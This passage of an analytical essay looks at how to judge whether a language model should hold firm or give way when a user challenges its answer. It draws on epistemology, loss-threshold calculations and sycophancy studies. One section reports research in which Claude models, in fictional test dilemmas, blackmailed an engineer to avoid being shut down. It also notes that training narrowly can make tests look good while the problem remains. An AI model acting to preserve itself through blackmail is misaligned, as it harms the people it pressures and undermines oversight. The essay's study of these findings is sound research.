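Simion objects to a different use of dispositions, John Greco's proposal that new information undermines your justification only if you are disposed to give up the belief in response to it when properly motivated. On that view, someone too stubborn ever to revise a belief would never have a reason to do so. Lasonen-Aarnio avoids this result by comparing a person's disposition with feasible alternatives instead of taking the standard from the person's own habits. For Simion, what counts as available evidence depends on the type of thinker, so bias doesn't excuse a sexist scientist who can't bring himself to listen to women. Applying either account to a model requires deciding which of the model's limits resemble that bias and which resemble the limits of a human brain.

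A function can come from a job as well as from a learning process. Simion compares Jones, a doctor who still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because he has stopped reading about new developments, with Gerry, a layperson whose doctor once told him the same thing. Gerry's belief is still justified but Jones's isn't, because keeping up to date is part of a doctor's function. If a developer offers a model as a medical reference, one could argue that the role brings a similar requirement, whatever rewards shaped the model. But Simion wouldn't accept that every role can create such a requirement. A role that required people to disbelieve Black witnesses would impose only a bad social norm, because that norm would conflict with the function of generating knowledge.

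### Judging replies without settling whether models have beliefs

Lobelia has beliefs, but philosophers dispute whether language models do. Asking a model doesn't settle the matter, because its answer can depend on how the question is worded. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After training on documents about Claude's values, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

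Lasonen-Aarnio's framework doesn't require beliefs here, because it also covers choices and actions. She says that inanimate objects have dispositions too, although the ones she evaluates are psychological. The values carry over fairly easily from Lobelia's beliefs to a model's replies. A correct reply corresponds to a true belief, an incorrect reply to a false one, and declining to answer to suspending judgment.

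Some of the original evaluation does not carry over to models. Lobelia's belief is bad partly because it would often fail to rest on good reasons, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a reply to rest on reasons if no belief lies behind it. Simion's account is harder to transfer than Kelp's because it concerns justified belief and the generation of knowledge. Kelp treats belief as one kind of attempt among others, along with shots in archery and basketball, and things that attempt nothing, such as hearts, can also have functions. Even if a model's replies are only the output of a mechanism, we can ask whether the mechanism is good at producing correct ones.

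### Does training on replies produce the intended disposition?

Training on good replies can improve similar replies without changing much else. Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant refused to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. The rate of bad behaviour in the test dilemmas fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

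They then changed the training replies so that the assistant explained its ethical reasoning more fully, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. The assistant had refused in both sets of conversations, so the two sets were equally good judged by its actions alone, but they produced models with quite different tendencies.

Training on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked even better. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced bad behaviour in the tests as much as roughly 85 million tokens of the lookalike dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the lookalike dilemmas had not improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on lookalike dilemmas risky because it can produce good test results while leaving the wider problem in place,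 so that the test no longer detects it.

One explanation they offer for the original misbehaviour is that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the test dilemmas had the model using software tools on its own. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, many of which came from science fiction. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents about Claude's values, with an emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

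These studies concern ethical misconduct, so they don't show how far training on disputes about capitals would spread. The training by Ma and colleagues is more relevant, and it had the opposite problem, since learning to resist bad challenges also made their model worse at accepting good evidence. Training on a set of approved replies can therefore teach a habit that is too narrow or too broad, and you can't tell which from the replies alone.

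Anthropic's later reports are mixed. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company had Claude, without human direction, train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour. Claude found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. Developers can therefore expect to improve a chosen score, but Kutasov and colleagues give good reason to check other situations too. Lindsey is more pessimistic about that wider effect, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

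OpenAI had a similar difficulty evaluating an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update. Asking users whether they liked the replies was unlikely to reveal the problem, which was partly that the replies were too pleasing.

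### Training proceeds one reply at a time

It may seem odd to insist on judging dispositions if the developer trains by rating individual replies, since the disposition is just what results from those ratings. Lasonen-Aarnio's score also depends on individual cases, because it averages the values of single beliefs or choices. Calculating it requires first deciding that Canberra is a good answer and Istanbul is a bad one.

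A rating in training serves a different purpose from a verdict on the reply. A stubborn model and a careful model could both answer "Canberra" when challenged, in the same words, and earn the same reward. The reward is correct in both cases as a mark for accuracy, but it doesn't follow that both models responded well to the challenge, or that the developer should want more of whatever produced the two replies.

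The choice of training conversations shows the difference more clearly. In the earlier example, keeping a right answer under a misleading challenge earned the same mark in both training sets. The only difference was that one set also included wrong answers to correct. Blanket firmness got half marks on that set and a perfect score on the other. A developer who checked each rating separately would find nothing wrong with the set that lacked wrong answers. To see the problem, they would have to ask what disposition the ratings reward together.

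Users may still care more about a single reply than about the model's general disposition. If a model tells someone filling in a visa form that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul, its good disposition overall doesn't help them, and they can fairly complain that the answer was wrong. But if the developer responds by training the model to give way whenever a user mentions Ankara, it may also give way to someone who wrongly thinks Ankara is the capital of Syria.

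## When holding firm is good if right and wrong challenges look alike

Ideally, training would produce a model that holds firm only when its first answer was right. That may not be feasible, because the model may be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Whether training can do this depends on what signs of error the model has and whether they affect its reply.

### What the model has to go on

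Sometimes a model has no sign of whether a challenge is right. Suppose it guesses the birth year of an obscure painter, and the user replies "That's wrong." If nothing in the conversation or in the network's calculations differs between correct and incorrect guesses, the model can't respond to them differently.

More often there is some evidence of whether a challenge is right, such as the quality of the user's argument or the model's confidence in its first answer. Lee built predictors of whether a small model's first answer to a multiple-choice question was right. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, the predictors gave the right one the higher score up to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

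A model can also have information that a challenge is wrong without using it in its reply. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) studied conversations in which a user assumes something false. Outside the conversation, the researchers showed two models the false claim next to its correction and asked which was true. The models chose the correction more than 95 percent of the time, even for conversations in which they had caved on the first turn. Seeing the two claims side by side may have helped, so the test doesn't prove that the information was active during the conversation. But it's unlikely that the models caved simply because they didn't know the claim was false.

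If a model has no sign of whether a challenge is right, it needs more knowledge or a way to look things up. If it has a partial sign, the developer has to decide how strong the sign should be before the model gives way. If the sign has no effect on the reply, further training might teach the model to use it.

### What is feasible for a model

Lasonen-Aarnio ties feasibility to human cognitive design, which is a fairly stable standard because human minds have broadly the same limits and nobody can redesign them. A model's weights limit it too, but a developer produced those weights and can train them further. So it helps to judge the model's reply separately from the developer's choice of training.

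When we judge a reply, the alternatives should be dispositions that the model could show with its present weights. On a strict reading of "could", these include only the replies it already gives, with their current probabilities. Lasonen-Aarnio lets context help settle what "could" means, and a looser reading seems better here too. We can include what the same weights do after modest changes, such as a longer reply or a differently worded question. Then a model that gives in to a false claim but rejects it when asked separately had a better disposition available.

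Some limits come from outside the model, such as the cap on reply length that kept Lee's Qwen3-4B from correcting more of its wrong answers. When the company running a model sets such a cap, we could compare it to tiredness, which Lasonen-Aarnio idealises away, or to having no phone to call the trapped miners. The second comparison seems closer, because nothing the model writes can lift the cap. We can still criticise the company, though, because it could have chosen a different cap.

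To judge the developer, we have to ask what further training could have achieved. Lasonen-Aarnio adds that a person must be able to have all the dispositions in question together, not just each one alone. Ma and colleagues ran into this problem with Llama-3.2-3B. Training it only to keep right answers under pressure worked on all four of their datasets, and training it only to accept good evidence worked on three. When they trained it on both kinds of example, both behaviours improved on only two.

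Results for other models varied. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same joint training improved both behaviours on three of the four datasets. On one of those three, the rate at which the model wrongly gave way fell by 47 percentage points, and the rate at which it accepted good evidence rose by about 14.

The failure of one training method doesn't show that models can't learn both to resist wrong challenges and to accept right ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly and had a user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method accepted 65 to 80 percent and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

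*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) builds the two aims into the reward. One part rewards a model for giving the same answers whether or not the user claims authority, and another rewards it for following the supplied evidence. If methods like these keep improving, the best disposition feasible last year may not be good enough this year, whereas Lasonen-Aarnio's standard for human beings doesn't rise in this way.

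### The rule for a model that can't discriminate

Suppose a model has no usable sign of error, so it can only hold firm every time or give way every time. Let $q$ be the share of challenged answers that were right. Let $Y$ be the loss from giving way when the answer was right, and $H$ the loss from holding firm when it was wrong. The other two outcomes have zero loss.

Holding firm does harm only when the answer was wrong, so it loses $(1-q)H$ per challenge on average. Giving way loses $qY$. Always holding firm is therefore better when

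$$(1-q)H < qY, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{H}{H+Y}.$$

This has the same form as the rule for when Lobelia should keep her belief. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the model should hold firm when more than half of the challenged answers were right. If keeping a wrong answer is four times as bad as abandoning a right one, it should hold firm only when more than 80 percent were right.

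Suppose a model faces 1,000 challenges with $q = 0.7$, so that 700 of its answers were right and 300 were wrong. If both losses equal 1, always holding firm loses 300 and always giving way loses 700. If $H = 4$ instead, always holding firm loses 1,200 and always giving way still loses 700. Always giving way is then better, even though most of the model's answers were right.

It might seem sensible to hold firm at random 70 percent of the time, to match the share of right answers. With equal losses, this policy would lose

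$$0.7(300) + 0.3(700) = 420,$$

which is worse than always holding firm. A random mixture's expected loss is just a weighted average of the losses from the two pure policies, so it can't beat the better one.

The rule assumes that a model which gives up a wrong answer ends up with the right one. But if the model says that the capital of Turkey is Istanbul and the user says Izmir, both are wrong. Let $s$ be the share of wrong answers that giving way would actually repair, and suppose that moving to another wrong answer is as bad as keeping the first. Holding firm is then better when

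$$q > \frac{sH}{sH+Y}.$$

With equal losses and $s = 0.5$, the model should hold firm if more than a third of its challenged answers were right. A bare "That's wrong" often has a low $s$ because it doesn't suggest another answer.

### Acting on a partial sign

Now suppose that the model has some sign $x$, such as low confidence in its first answer. The likelihood ratio compares how often that sign appears with right answers and with wrong ones:

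$$L(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{right})}{P(x \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Among all challenges, a share $qP(x \mid \text{right})$ have the sign and a right answer, while a share $(1-q)P(x \mid \text{wrong})$ have the sign and a wrong one. Comparing the losses as before, the model should hold firm when

$$L(x) > \frac{(1-q)H}{qY}.$$

With $q = 0.7$ and equal losses, the right-hand side is about 0.43. A sign that is twice as common among wrong answers as among right ones has a ratio of 0.5, so the model should still hold firm. With $H = 4$, the right-hand side is about 1.71, and the model should give way unless the sign clearly favours its answer.

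A partial sign can save a lot. Suppose that a model uses one to hold firm on 85 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Over the same 1,000 challenges it abandons 105 right answers and keeps 90 wrong ones. It loses 195 when the mistakes are equally bad, compared with 300 for always holding firm. With $H = 4$ it loses

$$105 + 4(90) = 465,$$

compared with 700 for always giving way.

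### Raising the threshold or improving discrimination

A developer who wants the model to keep more than 85 percent of its right answers can raise the threshold, so that the model needs stronger signs of error before it changes its answer. But this also makes it keep more wrong answers.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies signal detection theory, a standard method for separating the two effects, to language models. In this framework, every challenged answer has a score for how strong the signs of error are. The scores of right answers form one bell curve, and those of wrong answers form another with the same width but a higher average. The model gives way when the score passes the threshold. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

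If the model holds firm on a share $h_R$ of right answers and $h_W$ of wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(h_R) - z(h_W),$$

where $z(h)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $h$ of the area below it. For the model that keeps 85 and 30 percent, $d'$ is $1.04 - (-0.52) = 1.56$. Raising the threshold leaves $d'$ unchanged. To keep 97 percent of its right answers, the model needs $z(h_R) = 1.88$, so $z(h_W)$ must be $1.88 - 1.56 = 0.32$. That means keeping about 63 percent of its wrong answers.

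The table gives the losses for several dispositions over 1,000 challenges with $q = 0.7$ and $Y = 1$. The last four have the same discrimination and differ only in their thresholds.

| Disposition | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Loss if $H = 1$ | Loss if $H = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold firm | 100% | 100% | 300 | 1,200 |
| Always give way | 0% | 0% | 700 | 700 |
| Low threshold | 67% | 13% | 270 | 387 |
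| Original threshold | 85% | 30% | 195 | 465 |
| Slightly higher threshold | 91% | 41% | 186 | 555 |
| Much higher threshold | 97% | 63% | 210 | 777 |

The slightly higher threshold is about the best one when the mistakes are equally bad, and the low threshold is about the best when $H = 4$. With $H = 4$, the model with the much higher threshold does worse than a model that always gives way, although it looks impressive if we count only the right answers it keeps. If the developer could instead raise $d'$ to about 2.4, the model could keep 97 percent of its right answers and still only 30 percent of its wrong ones. Its loss would then be 111 if the mistakes were equally bad.

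Some attempts to make models firmer seem mainly to raise the threshold for changing any answer, right or wrong. Lee tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal state as it replies. In one version, the share of right answers that Qwen3-4B abandoned fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 percent to 1.5 percent, and its accuracy didn't change. Lee then applied the steering only when a predictor classified the first answer as right. This added at most 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, while a perfect predictor would have added 6.9.

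*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to refusals of unsafe requests. It found that standing instructions changed how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in scenes where a user pushes for something the model shouldn't say or do, and found that newer models give in less. A higher threshold for giving in could produce that result by itself, so it doesn't show that newer models are better at telling when they should give in.

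To measure whether a model can tell right challenges from wrong ones, researchers also have to challenge its wrong answers. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tested how ten models responded when a user suggested a wrong option after a right answer, or the right option after a wrong answer. SmolLM3-3B followed every suggestion, so it didn't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones at all. Gemma3-4B did worse, abandoning 50 percent of its right answers and accepting only 36 percent of the valid corrections. GPT-4o did best, abandoning 8 percent of its right answers and accepting 80 percent of the valid corrections.

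Which of two of the older commercial models has the better disposition depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 3.9 percent of its right answers but accepted only 31.6 percent of valid corrections. Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned 47.6 percent and accepted 99.8 percent. If we apply these rates to the 1,000 challenges and count every rejected correction as holding firm, the loss is about 233 for GPT-4o-mini and 334 for Claude 3.5 Haiku when the mistakes are equally bad. With $H = 4$, it is about 848 for GPT-4o-mini and 336 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

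### Rechecking or admitting doubt

A model doesn't have to choose between keeping its answer and dropping it. It can look the answer up, work through the question again or tell the user that it isn't sure. Suppose that one of these options has a fixed cost $C$ in every case, which covers the delay and any harm from an unhelpful reply. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer was right, given whatever sign the model has. The third option wins when it costs less than either of the others:

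$$C < (1-p)H \quad \text{and} \quad C < pY, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{C}{Y} < p < 1 - \frac{C}{H}.$$

If $C$ is 0.2 and the mistakes are equally bad, the model should recheck whenever the probability is between 20 and 80 percent. With $H = 4$, the upper limit rises to 95 percent. A model with no sign at all would lose 200 by rechecking all 1,000 answers, only 5 more than the model with a partial sign. But if $C$ is above $HY/(H+Y)$, which is 0.5 with equal losses, rechecking is never the best option.

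Real rechecks sometimes go wrong, and then the calculation has to include the damage they do. Lee's Qwen3-4B got about 66 percent of its first answers right. When it had room for a long reply, its corrections outweighed the right answers it abandoned, and the net gain per challenge over always holding firm was

$$0.34(0.432) - 0.66(0.136) = 0.057.$$

With equal losses, the longer reply is worthwhile only if the loss from its extra time and computing is less than 0.057 of the loss from a wrong answer. With $H = 4$, that limit rises to about 0.50.

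Lee turns the same comparison into a break-even rule. If a challenge leads a model to correct a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandon a share $k$ of its right ones, the challenge improves accuracy when the model's initial accuracy is below $c/(c+k)$. For OLMo-2 7B on a set of science questions, the break-even point was 74.2 percent. The model's initial accuracy was 76.6 percent, and it fell by an estimated 1.2 points after the challenge, although the margin of error included a possible gain.

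Larger models seem to gain more from reconsidering. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, challenged eight models of different sizes. In the smallest Qwen model, objections turned right answers wrong at five times the rate they turned wrong answers right. In the largest, the ratio was 0.7. By Lee's rule, the break-even share rises from about 17 percent to 59 percent. Some of this difference may arise because larger models know more, rather than because they are better at telling when an objection is right. A small model that abandons a wrong answer often won't know the right one.

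Saying "I'm not sure" takes less work than rechecking, but it can leave the user with a false belief. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) asked people to rate false statements after reading a model's response to them. English and German speakers rated the statements inaccurate about 29 percent of the time when the model pushed back only indirectly, and between 44 and 47 percent of the time when it explicitly refuted them. If the first answer was right, a vague expression of doubt may do nearly as much harm as giving way.

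A model could also seem careful by being uncertain about everything. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tested whether models changed their conclusions when one premise of an argument changed. One small model never abandoned a conclusion that still held, but only because it answered "Uncertain" in every case. For a similar reason, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts changes from a right answer to "Uncertain" separately from changes to a wrong answer.

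Passing the question to someone else is another form of the third option, and models already do it more often where a mistake could be serious. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57 percent of their replies to challenges about health advice, but in only 6 percent of those about facts. Treating the cost $C$ as fixed is a simplification, since "ask your doctor" is a much greater burden for someone who can't easily see one.

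### How often are users who object right?

All these rules depend on $q$, which we can't infer from a model's general accuracy. If users objected only to wrong answers, $q$ would be zero however accurate the model was, and the best policy would be to always give way.

The best evidence comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which used real conversations between people and OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025. Huang selected replies in which the model openly disagreed with something the user had said, and a language model judged whether the disagreement was correct. Among users who replied, 19.3 percent pushed back when the model was right and 23.8 percent when it was wrong, so a user's objection was only slight evidence that the model was wrong.

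Huang reports that most of the judged positions were correct. If the share was three quarters, which fits the paper's margins of error, the share of disputed positions that were correct is

$$q = \frac{0.75(0.193)}{0.75(0.193) + 0.25(0.238)} \approx 0.71.$$

This is close to the 0.7 in the examples, but it is a rough figure. It comes from users defending their own positions, and people might object more selectively when a model gets a capital city wrong. Some of the "wrong" cases were also unjustified refusals or objections rather than factual errors.

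Developers often test models with another model playing the user, which can give a misleading $q$. When GPT-6 Luna played the user in Huang's study, it pushed back in 21 percent of cases where the assistant was right and 49 percent where it was wrong. With the same three-quarters assumption, $q$ would be about 0.56. If keeping a wrong answer were one and a half times as bad as abandoning a right one, holding firm would be better only if $q$ were above 0.6. A developer who relied on the simulated users would therefore want the model to give way, although holding firm would be better given the $q$ from real conversations.

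The figure also varies with the model and the user. *ChatBench* (2025) found that people were much more likely to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes than the stronger GPT-4o's. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who kept questioning a model until it made something up, and another user who dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. An average over these two users would not describe either conversation well.

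The model's policy also affects $q$. If people learn that a model always gives way to anyone who claims to be an expert, more people who are wrong may start making that claim. A developer who measured $q$ before introducing the policy would have to measure it again afterwards.

### Who chooses the losses, and who bears them

How often objecting users are right is a factual question once someone has chosen which conversations to count, but the losses are value judgments. A developer usually chooses both the conversations and the losses for everyone at once, although a hospital that deploys the model may know more about its users, and a user may know that the answer will decide what dose to take. Lasonen-Aarnio lets the value of a belief depend on the practical stakes, so she could accept different thresholds for different uses. Letting the user set the losses entirely would still be odd, since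 a user who hates contradiction might set $H$ very high.

The way a developer scores replies can set the losses without anyone discussing them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a scoring model compared weaker models' replies from before and after users gave feedback. It preferred the later reply 74 percent of the time when shown the feedback and 29 percent of the time without it. Showing the scorer what the user wanted made it much more likely to favor giving way.

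Even with well-chosen losses, a policy that is good on average can fail an identifiable group of users. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 challenges come from lay users, and the model was right in 640 of them. The other 200 come from specialists, and the model was right in only 60. Overall, $q$ is still 0.7, so with equal losses, always holding firm is better than always giving way. But specialists account for 140 of the 300 cases in which the model wrongly holds firm, although they make only a fifth of the challenges.

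If the model can tell who the specialists are, it should give way to them and hold firm with everyone else, which lowers the total loss to $160 + 60 = 220$. Treating everyone alike would then no longer be the best feasible disposition, so the specialists' complaint would count against the model under Lasonen-Aarnio's test.

The problem is harder if the model has only the users' word that they are specialists. Suppose that some lay users who are wrong also claim to be specialists. Once more than 80 of those 640 users make the claim, giving way to everyone who makes it loses more right answers than it gains. If the model therefore holds firm, the real specialists could fairly say that they are worse off because of other people's false claims. The developer could reply that no feasible policy based on users' claims does better overall, but that wouldn't show that the burden on specialists is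 fair.

The group may also have nothing to do with expertise. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed 26.7 percent of its "Yes" answers when told that an expert disagreed, but only 5.3 percent of its "No" answers. If "Yes" meant that someone qualified for a benefit, applicants whom the model had rightly approved might have their approvals reversed far more often than its overall reversal rate suggests.

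One response is to minimise the loss to the worst-off group instead of the average loss. In the example, always holding firm gives specialists a loss of 0.7 per challenge and lay users 0.2, while always giving way gives them 0.3 and 0.8. Holding firm is still better by this standard, because its worst-off group loses 0.7 rather than 0.8. But rechecking every answer, at a loss of 0.2 for each group, would reduce the specialists' loss from 0.7 to 0.2 and leave the lay users no worse off than holding firm does, even if the model could not tell the two groups apart.

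## What tests can show about a model's disposition

A developer may know which disposition would be best for a model and still not know which one it has. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and the model answers 408. The user replies, "That's wrong, it's 398", and the model keeps 408, which is correct. The model might never change an answer, it might hold firm only on arithmetic, or it might discount any claim that comes without support. All three dispositions would produce this reply, though they would lead to different replies in other cases.

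| Challenge | Stubborn about everything | Confident in arithmetic only | Distrusts unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial of a product | Holds firm | Holds firm | Holds firm |
| Correct working that shows a product is wrong | Holds firm | Holds firm | Gives way |
| Bare denial of a capital | Holds firm | Gives way | Holds firm |
| An atlas that contradicts a capital | Holds firm | Gives way | Gives way |

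Repeating the conversation about 408 a thousand times wouldn't separate the dispositions that could explain the model's answer. A tester has to vary the subject and the quality of the challenge, and even then the results may not point to a single disposition. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that a belief usually shows several dispositions working together, and that people sometimes do things they aren't generally disposed to do. For example, someone who avoids cold water may still jump into an icy lake because of the company, a boisterous mood and some life-changing news. Similarly, a model might keep its answer of 408 because it is fairly sure of the product and the user showed no working, though neither reason would have been enough alone.

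### The generality problem

Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, has long faced the difficulty of choosing the right description of that process. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Siscoe, in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, gives the example of someone who looks out of a window at night and sees a street lamp about fifty feet away. The process is very reliable if described as seeing large objects at fifty feet, but quite unreliable if described as seeing things at fifty feet at night. Both descriptions are true, so the reliabilist needs a reason to prefer one. It would be circular to decide first that the belief is justified and then pick the description that agrees.

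The reply of 408 raises the same problem. Suppose the model never gives way, and 95 percent of its challenged arithmetic answers were right, but only 60 percent of all its challenged answers were. With the values used for Lobelia, keeping beliefs is a good policy if fewer than a third of them are false. The model's disposition is then good if we describe it as keeping its arithmetic answers, but bad if we describe it as keeping its answers in general.

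Lasonen-Aarnio replies by distinguishing real dispositions from mere descriptions. A stubborn model fits the description "keeps its answers about arithmetic or about towns beginning with K", but two replies that fit this description needn't have come about in the same way. Beliefs that show a real disposition share an objective similarity, so the disposition can help explain them. On her view, it is a matter of fact which real dispositions a person shows on a given occasion, so the evaluator can't choose them to suit a verdict. The evaluator still has to choose the relevant cases, and Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that a version of the problem returns there.

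Siscoe doubts that dispositions help. He considers Ernest Sosa's proposal that a community's standards settle which dispositions matter. Gulliver can truly call the chairs in Lilliput fragile while the Lilliputians truly deny it, so perhaps "disposed to believe the truth" also depends on who is speaking. On one account, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases, holding its internal make-up fixed. A community might set the proportion so that vision counts as a disposition to believe the truth and night vision doesn't. But we still wouldn't know whether to attribute the belief about the street lamp to vision or to night vision.

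That account suits language models well because we can hold the weights fixed and measure the proportion. We could find that a model keeps 95 percent of its arithmetic answers and 60 percent of its geography answers. But we couldn't tell from those figures which description best explains why it kept 408.

Siscoe also argues that when a dispositional theory improves on reliabilism, the improvement comes from something other than its appeal to dispositions. In one example, a deceiving demon gives a person experiences just like ours. Her beliefs are mostly false, yet they seem as justified as our own. Sosa explains this by judging her dispositions by whether they lead to truth in the actual world. A reliabilist can give the same kind of explanation using processes that are reliable in the actual world, without mentioning dispositions.

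Siscoe's criticism could extend to Lasonen-Aarnio's test, since a reliabilist could also compare a process with the best feasible alternative. The comparison would still be just as useful to a developer who wants to predict a model's replies, because Siscoe disputes the claim that dispositions rescue a theory of justification, and the developer doesn't need such a theory.

An evaluator can reach some verdicts without identifying a model's exact disposition. If the model keeps its right and wrong answers equally often after every kind of challenge, it isn't distinguishing between them, whatever the explanation. But to predict how it will respond to a new kind of challenge, the evaluator needs to know which of the model's habits go together.

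### Is there a separate disposition to defer to users?

The word "sycophancy" suggests that models have a particular disposition to agree with whoever is talking to them. Shapira and colleagues tested whether this disposition is distinct or part of a wider tendency to adopt information in the conversation.

Researchers gave two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. In some conversations this sentence came with the question, and in others it followed "Are you sure?" after the model had answered.

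The researchers kept the wrong option the same and changed who endorsed it. Experts, textbooks and several sources in agreement got the models to change their answers far more often than the user did, and the user did so more often than a friend with no stated expertise. When the researchers described a source as right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, the models followed it more often as the figure rose. An answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of the tool's answer. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers chose the source's option more often.

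These results are hard to explain if the models are simply trying to agree with the user. The audience test mentioned earlier is also evidence against that explanation, since the user's false claim had about the same effect when only a private grader would see the reply. That result would mean little if the models had ignored who would read the reply, so the researchers added a second decision to the prompt, where the best choice depended on the audience. In one version, an option called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. This let the researchers check that the models could use the audience information when it mattered.

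The audience test shows that a model's deference doesn't depend on the user seeing a particular reply, but it can't show how the habit arose. The model could have learned to defer because raters liked it, and then kept doing so when no rater was present.

If deferring to users is part of a wider tendency, models that defer less to users should also defer less to other sources. The earlier comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet 5 fits this, since Opus 5 was much less likely to follow either the user or a credible source. But Opus 5 might just have been more confident in its first answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model's behavior with and without instructions against sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to follow credible sources. In the leading models, the drop in following users and the drop in following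 credible sources had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was 0.90 in two smaller open models, which the researchers also steered by changing their internal states.

### Removing a thousand weights

Two habits can go together without having a common cause, so the researchers intervened on the weights of the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model gave way to an unsupported claim or expression of doubt from the user. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set the weight to zero. If $\ell$ is the loss, a number that rises as a reply becomes less probable, the estimate for one reply is

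$$-w\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and instructions, then set 1,000 of the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. That is about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, the rate at which Llama gave in fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent. When the user pushed back after its answer, the rate fell from 84.7 to 48.6 percent. Removing 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size made almost no difference. Most of the models' scores on reading, knowledge and programming tests changed little, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

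None of the examples used to choose the weights involved a credible source or a correct suggestion, but removing the weights still made both models less responsive to valid corrections. The table shows how far a claim moved each model towards the answer the claim supported, measured as the change in that answer's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. This measure can detect a shift even when the model's final answer stays the same.

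| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The intervention reduced Llama's movement towards the user's errors by about 35 percent and its movement towards valid corrections by more than half, which would make it a poor remedy for sycophancy. In Qwen the reductions were about 42 and 25 percent, so the intervention affected deference to the user more than it affected useful updating.

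Shapira and colleagues then chose a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. This set shared 39 percent of its weights with the original set in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen. A set chosen using a fact-recall task shared 1 percent or less. But when the researchers repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, the two sets shared 85 percent of their weights in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen. So the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, but they may also rely on many different ones.

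It therefore seems unlikely that models have a wholly separate disposition to defer to users, at least on factual questions. The evidence fits a general readiness to accept claims, which varies with the apparent quality of the source and is somewhat stronger when the source is the user. This matters for Lasonen-Aarnio's test because the relevant cases are those in which the same disposition operates. If the habit that makes a model accept "it's Sydney" also makes it accept a correct atlas, an evaluator has to count both cases.

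Shared weights are still only indirect evidence about dispositions in her sense, because she looks for them at the psychological level. Two quite different habits could use some of the same weights, just as singing and shouting both use the lungs.

### How narrow the tendencies can be

Some behaviour called sycophancy isn't part of this general tendency. Removing the 1,000 weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal choices. Even giving way on a factual question may involve more than one habit, depending on what the user says.

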